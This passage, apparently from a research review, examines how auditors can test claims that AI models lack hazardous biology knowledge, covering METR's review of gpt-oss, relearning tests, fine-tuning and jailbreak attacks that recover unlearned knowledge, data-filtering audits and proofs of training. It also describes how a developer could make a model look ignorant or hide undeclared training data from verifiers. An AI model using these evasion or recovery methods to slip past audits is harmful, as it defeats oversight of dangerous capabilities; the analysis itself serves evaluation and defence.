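METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and published its assessment two months later. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR counts eight, plus one partly addressed. Some affected the result. An earlier version of ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in laboratory protocols, had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added training data more like that test, because experts still outperformed the model on it.

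METR's main remaining concern was the threshold. When it asked what score would place a model at High, OpenAI first replied that it makes this judgement holistically. After a second request, OpenAI said that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. In the notation above, outsiders know *M* but not *T*, so they cannot calculate the margin. The margin may be thin, because METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold and notes that it had already passed the expert level on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. A retrained model that performs about as well as o3 on some tests is not far from the threshold either.

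METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrow review. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over the published review. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change. The threat model also left out better-funded actors. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights, which a less capable attacker could use.

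Wallace and colleagues give further reasons why they may have underestimated what the model could do. Their training data was fairly small, and they gave the model only basic tools. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the original training text and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the researchers did not try restoring the missing documents. They suggest that doing so might bring no quick gain, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose biology data the company had not reduced in this way. The similar performance may also mean that reducing the data removed little ability in the first place. Either way, a developer who claimed that Model F lacks hazardous knowledge would need to run this test, because restoring the deleted documents is the obvious thing for an attacker to try.

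The researchers did not retrain the other open-weight models they compared with gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already get from those models. This gap favours OpenAI's conclusion, because gpt-oss may add even less than the results suggest. But a small addition can still be dangerous. Wallace and colleagues point out that a series of releases could each add a little and together reach the High level, so developers also have to consider the total risk.

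The result also dates from August 2025. Anyone can still download the same weights and apply methods, training data and helper models that did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests, so a margin that was wide enough at release can shrink even if the model doesn't change.

### Publishing the floor

Riegler and colleagues propose that developers publish capability as a lower bound and disclose the elicitation conditions, including what they tried and what they left out. For gpt-oss, OpenAI might report that after retraining with its own methods, on a budget of at least a million dollars and without the filtered documents, the model scored below o3 on three of four biology tests. Readers could then see that the result doesn't cover an attacker who has a larger budget or restores the documents. Most of these details are already in OpenAI's paper, but a reader who sees only "did not reach High" would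 miss them.

They also say that a developer who keeps the weights private should keep monitoring the model after release, and that one who publishes them should do its elicitation testing first, as OpenAI did. They want independent parties to have the resources to run their own elicitation, since a developer's result reflects its own ideas about how to bring out a model's ability. METR could recommend tests, for example, but OpenAI ran them.

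The proposal would make capability claims more honest, but it would not close the elicitation gap. Riegler and colleagues concede that the gap is also the best argument for restricting access to a model, because a developer who cannot tell how much others will get out of the model has good reason to limit who can use it.

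## Can the cost of relearning show that knowledge is gone?

In Dang and colleagues' experiment, ordinary questions elicited almost no biology from an unlearned model, but training it on five texts about cybersecurity restored most of its biology knowledge. This return of removed knowledge is called relearning. An auditor who is allowed to retrain a model can measure how much training relearning takes. If a model relearns a subject far faster than a model that never encountered it can learn it, most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

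### Timing a model against one that never knew

In a hypothetical example, a model scored 60% on a biology test before its developer tried to remove the knowledge. An auditor trains three models on the same biology papers and counts how many training steps (weight updates) each needs to reach 60%.

| Model (invented figures) | Steps to reach 60% | Share of the reference's steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, which never saw the subject | 10,000 | 100% |
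| Candidate A | 300 | 3% |
| Candidate B | 9,500 | 95% |

Three hundred steps of training cannot have taught Candidate A everything the reference model learned in 10,000, so A's weights must already have contained the rest. Candidate B needed 9,500 steps, almost as many as the reference. The 500-step difference could come from a few surviving fragments of knowledge or from chance, because training runs vary. If the auditor repeats the reference's training and the runs take between 9,000 and 11,000 steps, B is indistinguishable from a model that never had the knowledge.

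Neither candidate's figure means much without the reference. A model trained on a lot of text about neighbouring subjects may learn a new one quickly, and a narrow test takes less training to pass than a broad one. For a fair comparison, the reference should match the candidate in size, design and training text, apart from the hazardous documents. That usually means pretraining a second model. For a frontier model, this would cost about as much as pretraining the model itself, which almost no outside auditor could afford. The auditor also has to tune the relearning runs separately for each model, because poor settings waste steps and make a model appear to have less knowledge than it does.

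*Beyond Data Filtering* ran the comparison at a small scale, using models of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. It measured how much biology text each model needed to match the baseline's loss, which is higher when a model predicts text less accurately.

| How the developers removed biology | Biology text needed to reach the baseline (tokens) |
|---|---|
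| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment articles | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking (SGTM) | 92 million |

The RMU model resembles Candidate A. It needed only 14% as much text to relearn biology as the strictly filtered model did, so most of its biology knowledge had survived. The SGTM model resembles Candidate B. SGTM lets labelled biology text change only a reserved part of the network during training, and the developer sets that part to zero at the end. The SGTM model matched the strictly filtered model on this measure, even though it had processed biology articles throughout training.

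Filtering can remove more or less of a subject. Of the two filtered models, the one whose training data kept medicine and chemistry articles caught up sooner. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports a much larger difference between references. In its 1.8-billion-parameter models, with medicine as the subject, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing a filter that removed individual medical tokens took 13 times as many. The same unlearned model would therefore score 67% against the document-filtered reference and 8% against the token-filtered one. Document filtering leaves in medical passages from documents that are mostly about something else, which probably gives that reference a head start. An auditor who used it could miss much of the knowledge that survived unlearning.

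### Facts that cannot teach one another

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) objected to relearning time mainly because it lacks a reliable baseline, and they proposed a test that avoids most of this problem.

They first define removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should look the same whichever year is correct. Formally, let *Y* be the answer, θ the original weights and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete when

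*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. Collect facts that the model should have forgotten and that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Divide them at random into a training set *T* and a test set *V*.
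3. Retrain the unlearned model on *T*.
4. Ask it about *V*.

In an ordinary relearning test, a correct answer might come from knowledge already in the weights or from the retraining. Here nothing in *T* contains or implies the answers to *V*, so any rise in accuracy on *V* must come from knowledge already in the weights. The auditor still needs to check that *T* doesn't reveal the answers. Deeb and Roger did this for randomly generated birthdays. They took a model that had never learned the birthdays and trained it on *T*. It got at most 31.2% of *V* right, where guessing gives 25%.

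The researchers applied the test to Llama 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, after unlearning with three methods, including RMU. Each run used 628 multiple-choice questions for retraining and 157 for testing. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This percentage slightly overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original scored 70%, a model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of 36%. Even so, a rate of 88% suggests that unlearning removed little of the knowledge. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. In one experiment, the researchers pushed RMU until the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the forgotten facts.

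The result was different for the birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above chance. Facts added late may be easier to remove than facts learned over months of pretraining. Benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them, as TOFU does with its fictitious authors, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for real hazardous knowledge.

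A failure to recover the facts is weaker evidence. Retraining on *T* works by reversing a general habit of withholding, so it also affects *V*. If each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, exposing some would not expose the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build a difficult case by teaching birthdays to the first half of a model's layers and unlearning some of them in the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining restored it to 83%. They do not claim that a more natural case of hidden knowledge would behave the same way.

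The test also works much better for isolated facts than for skills. An auditor cannot easily split the ability to troubleshoot an experiment into independent pieces, because practice on one problem helps with the next. Even the WMDP questions needed pruning because some rely on the same information.

### From tampering to unseen jailbreaks

An auditor can also use retraining to learn about attackers who never change the weights. No list of prompts can include jailbreaks that haven't been invented yet, but a tampering attack, which changes the weights or internal activations, may reach the same knowledge more directly. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether success with one kind of attack predicts success with the other.

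They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, kept eight snapshots from each and added one published model, for a total of 65 models that should have lost their WMDP biology knowledge. They then ran five input attacks and six tampering attacks on these models. Each attack had to work for any question, so it could not succeed by steering the model towards one particular answer, as the prompt search in Rybak and colleagues' study could.

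On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of the five input attacks. On 60 models, fine-tuning also did at least as well as input attacks that researchers affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from the rest of the team. Gentler tampering, such as fine-tuning on harmless text, did not give a similar upper bound on what input attacks recovered, but its success tended to correlate with theirs.

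An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune a closed model can therefore treat the result as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might extract. If fine-tuning recovers very little, a future jailbreak will probably not recover much more. The data don't guarantee this, because the secret attacks extracted more than fine-tuning did on five models, all the models descend from one original, and snapshots from the same unlearning run are weaker evidence than separate tests. For Model R, the estimate is also too pessimistic to be useful, because fine-tuning would remove the refusals and expose everything the model knows. The auditor would learn only that a perfect jailbreak could do the same.

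Every fine-tuning attack stopped within 16 steps and used at most 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the biology score by more than 25 percentage points. Che and colleagues had no reference model, but so little training could hardly have taught the subject from nothing. The table gives the percentage of correct biology answers for some of the models and a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of their long answers.

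| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Quality of long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.68 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.76 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.13 |
| TAR (trains the model to withstand simulated tampering) | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.12 |

Circuit breaking resisted prompts almost perfectly but failed under fine-tuning, so its resistance to prompts did not show whether the knowledge was gone. TAR is the only method in the table that withstood both. But Che and colleagues found that the TAR models often struggled to write fluently, and a model that can barely form sentences may fail to relearn biology because it has trouble learning anything.

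### Removal or general damage?

A slow relearner could lack the knowledge or simply be broken. TRIAGE, a method that Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, published in September 2026, looks inside the model for the difference. For a given collection of text, it measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight:

*F*ᵢ = average over the texts of (∂*L*/∂θᵢ)²

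Here *L* is the loss and θᵢ is one weight. TRIAGE compares these sensitivities before and after unlearning on three collections: the subject to forget, neighbouring knowledge the model should keep, and general text. If unlearning changed only the target, the sensitivities should shift a lot on the first collection and hardly at all on the others.

Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B and then gave 11 of the resulting models the same small amount of retraining on the forgotten subjects.

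| Effect of the unlearning | Shift on the target subject | Shift on general text | Accuracy regained by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no change inside the model (3 methods) | At most 0.08% | 0.2–0.9% | About 0 points |
| Change concentrated on the target and its neighbours (5 methods) | 6–8% | 0.2–2.2% | 6–30 points |
| Damage throughout the model (3 methods) | 3–14% | 11–15% | 0–1 point |

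The first and last groups both regained almost nothing. The models in the first group had never lost the knowledge, while those in the last group had collapsed. An auditor who looked only at relearning would have credited the collapsed models with resisting it. The shift on general text distinguishes the two groups.

A standard test of general knowledge would also have caught the collapsed models, and its results for them agreed closely with TRIAGE's. TRIAGE adds more information about the middle group. DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer one reply over another, shifted the neighbouring subjects by 18% and the target by only 8%, while accuracy on the neighbouring subjects fell by 6.6%. The larger shift in the neighbouring subjects could be early evidence of damage that the questions missed, or an internal change with no practical effect. Ataee and Triantafillou say they cannot tell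 which from their results.

TRIAGE cannot certify removal. Across the 11 models, a larger shift on the target subject was associated with more recovery. Part of this association is inevitable, because a model that has lost nothing has nothing to recover, but a large internal change still gives no assurance that the knowledge is gone. An auditor who suspects general damage could also time how long the candidate and the reference take to learn a harmless subject that is new to both. If the candidate is also slow at that, its slowness in biology is weak evidence about what it knows.

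### Deep Ignorance

The three studies above mostly examined knowledge that developers had tried to remove after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on data with most of the hazardous text filtered out, then tested how long the models resisted retraining.

The filter's first stage used a list of key terms that a language model had extracted from the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set. It flagged any training document that contained two or more of these terms. The second stage was a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. Because the first stage cleared about 92% of the documents, the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the models.

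The researchers trained each model on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion tokens of selected material, including more scientific text. For both filtered models, they removed every suspect document from the first phase. In the second phase, the strong filter removed 9.36% of documents, while the weak filter used the classifier to reduce this to 4.96%. They also trained an unfiltered model of the same size for comparison.

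Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP, so O'Brien and colleagues kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. They also built a second test from 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options together and they compare the probability it assigns to each answer. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than models that had undergone circuit breaking.

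The order reversed when the researchers attacked the weights by fine-tuning each model for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the papers that the filter aimed to exclude. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as the models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which contains no hazardous biology, quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. The unchanged scores are some evidence that the knowledge was absent, though Wikipedia text also failed to revive the biology that Dang and colleagues' unlearned model still held.

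One attack, which altered the filtered models' internal activations, was surprisingly effective at raising their multiple-choice scores, but it didn't raise their scores on the stricter test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models to guess better. In another of their experiments, training models on deliberately false biology to confuse them often raised their scores, perhaps for a similar reason. An auditor who measures relearning with multiple-choice questions should expect some of the apparent recovery to be better test-taking.

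Filtering does not help when the attacker supplies the information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A developer who keeps the weights private could make use of the same weakness by offering a filtered model to everyone and connecting it to a database of sensitive literature only for trusted researchers.

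O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. The full attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. The researchers think getting good training data is harder for an attacker, and they leave open how much data a real attack would need. The result is therefore limited evidence for the absence claim. It shows that having the weights doesn't let an attacker skip the first 10,000 steps of that kind of training, but the experiment didn't test the comparison the claim depends on, which is between having the model and having no model at all.

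### Slow relearning without ignorance

The defence's developers reported the figure of 10,000 steps, and such figures tend to be lower when others test the defences. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers on tampering defences often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, while outside testers measured several hundred for the best. Most of that evidence concerns refusals and unlearning. Later studies of filtering by other teams support its advantage over RMU, though the margin ranges from 1.5 to 13 times as much training text.

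Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, give more reason to treat the absolute numbers carefully. They pretrained models of up to about a billion parameters on text filtered to remove medicine, then measured how much medical text each needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. The filter removed a fifth of the training text, yet the largest filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted training on 3,000 times as many tokens.

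The two studies used different tests of when a model had relearned the material, which probably explains most of the gap. One measured how well a model predicted medical papers, which can improve as the model picks up their vocabulary and style without learning much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. The studies also differed in model size and subject. Relearning costs from separate studies are therefore not comparable, and an auditor's figure means little without the test, the training text and the reference.

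The more serious challenge comes from models that Glarou and Jaggi deliberately trained against medical text. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered text, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them.

| Largest models (1.03 billion parameters) | Medical text needed to match the unfiltered model (tokens) | Compared with filtering alone |
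|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| The same, with RMU added after training | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Filtering individual medical tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Filtering documents and training against medicine | 2.09 million | 20 times |

In the worked example, this would be a candidate that needs 200,000 steps when the reference needs 10,000. It can't know less than nothing, so the extra steps must reflect how hard the model is to teach. General ability had barely suffered, so a check for overall damage would not explain them either. In their smallest models, training against medicine also slowed relearning when they left the medical documents in the ordinary training text. A developer whose model has read the hazardous material could therefore make it look ignorant by making it slow to retrain.

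The extra training needed for relearning is a real safeguard for a developer, although 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and Glarou and Jaggi call such budgets small. For an auditor, it means that fast relearning is much stronger evidence that knowledge remains than slow relearning is that it is gone. A model that relearns far faster than a sound reference still holds the knowledge, but one that relearns slowly may either lack it or have had training that obstructs relearning.

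Deeb and Roger foresaw this problem, and their test handles it better because it measures whether facts left out of the retraining come back, not how long retraining takes. They tried it on a model that other researchers had built to resist harmful fine-tuning. After a wide search over training settings, retraining recovered as much from that model as from the original. It is uncertain whether the test would work on models trained against a subject from the start. Glarou and Jaggi leave to future work whether such models contain less of the unwanted knowledge or only organise it differently.

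## Can the training data show that a model never learned something?

A model that fails every question and relearns slowly may lack the hazardous knowledge, or its developer may have trained it to look that way. The training data offers separate evidence. If the developer trained the model only on documents that don't teach the subject, the model had little to learn it from. A complete training record would also show whether the developer used hazardous text to make the model relearn more slowly, because that method requires giving the model the text.

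To make this argument for Model F, the hypothetical filtered model, an auditor has to define the hazardous content, measure how much of it the filter misses, sample the documents that remain after filtering, and confirm that the model's weights were trained on this corpus. A serious failure at any step undermines the absence claim.

### What the filter should catch

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They lacked labelled test documents, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. Its answers to ordinary science questions served as harmless examples, and answers to WMDP questions from a version that does not refuse served as harmful ones. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of harmful documents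 a classifier catches with the share of documents it flags that are harmful. A large model following a written definition of harm scored 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

The ranking did not carry over to the real corpus. Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the resulting model's score on weapons questions, but a two-step filter that added the large one slightly raised it. Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. They also read some of the documents the filter flagged and found that these matched the definition. This checks for false alarms but cannot reveal misses, because missed documents are in the part of the corpus that the filter passed.

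An F1 score also leaves the miss rate uncertain. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and their document classifier had an F1 score of 0.94 on web pages. A classifier with that score might catch 94% of the medical documents, or only 89% if it raised no false alarms. In a hypothetical corpus with four million hazardous documents, it would miss 240,000 at the higher rate and 440,000 at the lower. Another language model labeled the test documents, so the score measures agreement with that model, which may make the same mistakes as the classifier.

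Some text can help a model gain a hazardous ability without containing anything a reviewer would flag. Rathi and Radford wanted to remove whatever improves medical ability, but trained their classifiers to recognise medical knowledge, which is easier to label. They acknowledge that a passage can improve an ability without containing the knowledge itself. If auditors define hazardous content as what they can recognise by reading, some of this text will therefore remain in the corpus.

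### Reading 100,000 documents

Suppose Model F's filtered corpus contains 400 million documents, roughly the scale at which O'Brien and colleagues ran their filter. An auditor draws 100,000 of them at random, and specialists who read them find nothing hazardous. By the rule of three, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most three documents in 100,000 are hazardous. The whole corpus could still contain up to about 12,000 hazardous documents.

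This assumes the reviewers never miss a hazardous document. If they catch only 80%, the limit rises to 12,000 ÷ 0.8, or about 15,000. The auditor can estimate the catch rate by mixing known hazardous documents into the pile without telling the reviewers.

How much 12,000 documents could teach a model depends on what they contain. At OLMo-7B's rate of about 108 documents per simple fact, they could teach more than 100 facts, though that rate may not hold for hazardous biology. A clean sample of this size therefore cannot rule out a useful amount of hazardous knowledge.

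Lowering the limit to 100 documents would require checking a sample of 12 million and finding none that are hazardous. At a minute per document, that is 200,000 hours of reading, or about 100 working years. A language model could read faster, but then the auditor would have to measure how often it misses a hazardous document.

Random sampling is much better at detecting a filter that misses many hazardous documents. If the filter had missed 240,000 of them, the auditor would expect about 60 in the sample, so finding none would be strong evidence against a failure that large.

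If the filter gives each document a score, the auditor can also concentrate on those that came closest to removal, and might read 100,000 of the closest four million. Finding no hazardous documents would limit the number in that group to about 120, but wouldn't limit the number in the other 396 million. The auditor still needs the random sample of all the documents, because filters often examine most documents only briefly. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues used would have passed a hazardous document without further review if it contained fewer than two of the listed key terms.

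### What the leftovers taught

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on the same number of unfiltered documents. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (guessing gives 25%), which they describe as a 33% reduction relative to guessing. It did not significantly lower scores on their tests of harmless abilities. After correcting for guessing, the share of answers the model knew fell from about 12% to 8%, so about two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained. Even the unfiltered model knew little. The researchers also chose a filter that spared legitimate science, so a stricter one might remove more. But a regulator who assumed that filtering had removed all the hazardous knowledge from this model would have been wrong.

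The stray passages that document filters miss can be enough to teach a model something. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on English pages that occasionally quoted a little French, and researchers could still get basic French out of it. A filter that judges whole documents has to either delete such a page or keep the French. Rathi and Radford instead classified each token and replaced the medical ones with a blank. In a variant, the model still saw the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them.

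Researchers compared each filtered model with unfiltered models trained with less compute. After document filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. After token removal, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one 7,000th. Both kinds of filtering brought scores on two medical exams down to around chance. When the models answered in their own words, token filtering cut correctness to about a tenth of the unfiltered model's, while document filtering had a smaller effect.

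Reviewers who classify each sampled document by its main subject would miss the passages that made this difference, so they also need to look for hazardous passages in otherwise harmless documents. If the developer filtered tokens, the auditor should sample the text as the model received it, after the deletions.

### Did this corpus produce these weights?

A clean corpus is irrelevant if the developer trained the model on something else. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a proof of training data as a protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. The developer hands over the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier can then make several checks:

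- **Retraining.** The verifier repeats the training between two checkpoints and sees whether the result lands close to the second one.
- **Recent memory.** A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For a passage *d* and weights *W*, the verifier calculates *M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*. This should jump at the checkpoint that follows the model's training on *d*.
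- **Starting point.** The developer has to derive the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash, a short code calculated from the dataset that changes if any part of the data changes. This makes it hard to start from a model that already knows the subject and present a clean corpus as its whole training.

Choi and colleagues tested these ideas on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and on published checkpoints of other models with up to a billion. The two new checks, on memorization and on the starting point, used about 1.3% of the original training compute, excluding retraining, when the verifier tested 1% of the data. Together, the checks caught developers who spliced two training runs or overstated how much data they had used.

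The important attack on an absence claim is secretly training on extra text. The memory check cannot detect this, because the verifier does not have the secret text to test. When the researchers added undeclared data to one of 18 segments of the training run, the weights changed by a suspicious amount in that segment, and retraining exposed the addition. But they concede that a modest addition in a few segments would escape detection, and a developer could make the weight change smaller by skipping some of the declared data. A verifier who then retrained two of the 18 segments at random would have an 11% chance of picking the altered one.

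The protocol also excludes reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, because nobody knows in advance what data the model will produce. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes the weakness to small additions and lists verifying that a given dataset was not used in training as a problem for future research.

Liu and Sharma (2026) have since addressed that problem in *Training Witnesses*. For every training update, their system records a fingerprint of the model before and after, and a hash of the data. It replays a random selection of updates to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. Someone who holds the final model can then check whether a particular passage was in the training data without seeing the rest of the data. They tested the system on models with 100 million to two billion parameters. In training runs split across GPUs, it increased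 training time by at most 19%.

If the system replays each update with a probability of 1%, a developer who uses undeclared text in *k* updates escapes detection with a probability of 0.99^*k*, or about 5% at 300 updates. Liu and Sharma simulated attacks with the amounts of text that earlier research had found sufficient to plant hidden behaviour in a model. They spread the attacks evenly over the training run and detected them almost every time. A developer could instead concentrate the text in a few updates. For example, 12,000 documents averaging 1,000 tokens each would fit into 25 batches of the size that Choi and colleagues used, and replaying 1% of updates would miss all 25 about 78% of the time. Replaying 10% would cut this to 7% but take more computation. Text packed into so few updates might teach the model less.

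Hash matching finds only exact text, so it would miss a paraphrase or translation of a hazardous paper. The auditor therefore still needs to sample the corpus.

### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Liu and Sharma's practical version assumes that the developer cannot forge or take apart a disguised program running on the developer's own computers. Secure hardware replaces this assumption with trust in chip makers. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. It can sign a statement, called an attestation, about the code and data it has handled.

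Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built such a system from an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. It hashes the training data as the model reads it and signs that hash together with hashes of the operation and the output. It can also attest to changes the developer makes to a dataset, which could in principle include running a filter. The overhead was under 11% for common operations. The security argument assumes that the Intel and NVIDIA hardware works as described, and does not cover physical attacks on the machine.

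*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) argues that secure hardware alone cannot settle disputes about which data a developer used. A hash identifies a file but doesn't describe its contents. It helps support a claim of absence when the auditor draws the 100,000 documents from the file whose hash appears in the attestation.

Attestation can also cover the tests. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which the developer loads the model and the auditor loads the questions into a trusted execution environment, so neither sees the other's secrets. This suits hazardous questions that an auditor cannot publish. Users can later check that their answers come from the model that produced the attested score, but the score reveals nothing about the training data.

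| Proposal | What the evidence covers | Tested on | Reported cost | What the verifier must trust or protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Declared training data, but not small additions | Models of up to 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training compute, plus retraining | Must keep the data, weights and code confidential |
| Liu and Sharma | Every update, with a sample replayed | Models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters | Up to 1.19 times the training time | A disguised program on the developer's computers |
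| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Hashes of the data, operation and output | Intel processor with NVIDIA GPU | Under 11% for common operations | Intel and NVIDIA |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Test results for an identified model | A compressed model of 8 billion parameters | 21.7 times the cost of ordinary GPU use | Amazon's secure hardware |

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it, and it does not depend on a chip maker. The difficulty is the computing time it requires. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with ten million parameters, 1/200 the size of their own largest model.

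The name "proof of training" can also mislead a regulator. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that each update used committed data from proofs that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, which take much less computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves a statement about a model's performance on declared evaluation text, and that statement could be true whatever data the model was trained on. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to an authorised dataset without proving every training step. A claim that a model never learned something also needs evidence that the developer used no other training data.

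An auditor without training records can still look for traces of particular documents in the model. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) presents tests for whether a developer used a document, a collection or part of one, and evaluates them on texts including books, scientific papers and medical records. Such tests could catch a developer who falsely claims to have excluded a known collection. Finding no trace is weaker evidence, because a model can be trained on a document without retaining a detectable trace of it.

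### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Several developers of biological models have relied on data exclusion. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins, and it became substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect such proteins. Other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's abilities by retraining it on the excluded genomes, but without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can say how much of the lost ability returned.

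Maiwald and colleagues made the missing comparison for proteins by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the ESM-2 design, with eight million to three billion parameters. Protein databases label each entry by organism, which makes the hazardous set much easier to define than in text. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries.

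Filtering reduced the models' ability to predict the effects of viral mutations. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 when all viral proteins were excluded from training. Performance on other proteins improved equally with and without filtering. The filtered models still made about a third of the unfiltered models' gain on viruses, probably because viral and non-viral proteins have much in common.

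Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all the lost performance and cost under $80 in computing, even for the largest model. Fine-tuning only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, closed 63% of the largest model's gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one stayed behind.

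These results are a problem for an absence claim, which compares the cost of getting an ability with and without the model. Pretraining used about 240 times as many tokens as the longest recovery run, so building the largest model from scratch would cost roughly $19,000 at the same price per token. An attacker who starts from the filtered model pays less than $80. Unless a comparable unfiltered model is available for free, these figures imply that the filtered model saves an attacker more than 99% of the computing cost, even though its training corpus was clean.

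Excluding data from training is better evidence that a model lacks certain facts than that it lacks skills it can quickly build from public data. Someone who retrains a text model on hazardous papers could get the facts by reading them. But protein sequences don't contain the ability to predict mutations, and most of what turns them into predictions comes from the model.

The study has limits. The researchers trained each model only once, and their tests measure performance on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. They also did not count the cost of finding and preparing the sequences, although most of the relevant data is public.

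### What can enter after a clean audit

A developer may add text that another model wrote to Model F's training data. If Model R, which has the hazardous knowledge, wrote some of that text, it can pass the knowledge on. The auditor can sample the generated text along with the rest, as long as the developer's record includes it. The check is harder if Model F learns to copy the probabilities that Model R gives to each token, because a reviewer who reads the text sees only part of what Model F learns from. Which knowledge is passed on may also depend on what the first model reveals in its outputs. Rathi and Radford cite a study in which a model that learned from a model that had been through unlearning matched one trained only on harmless data.

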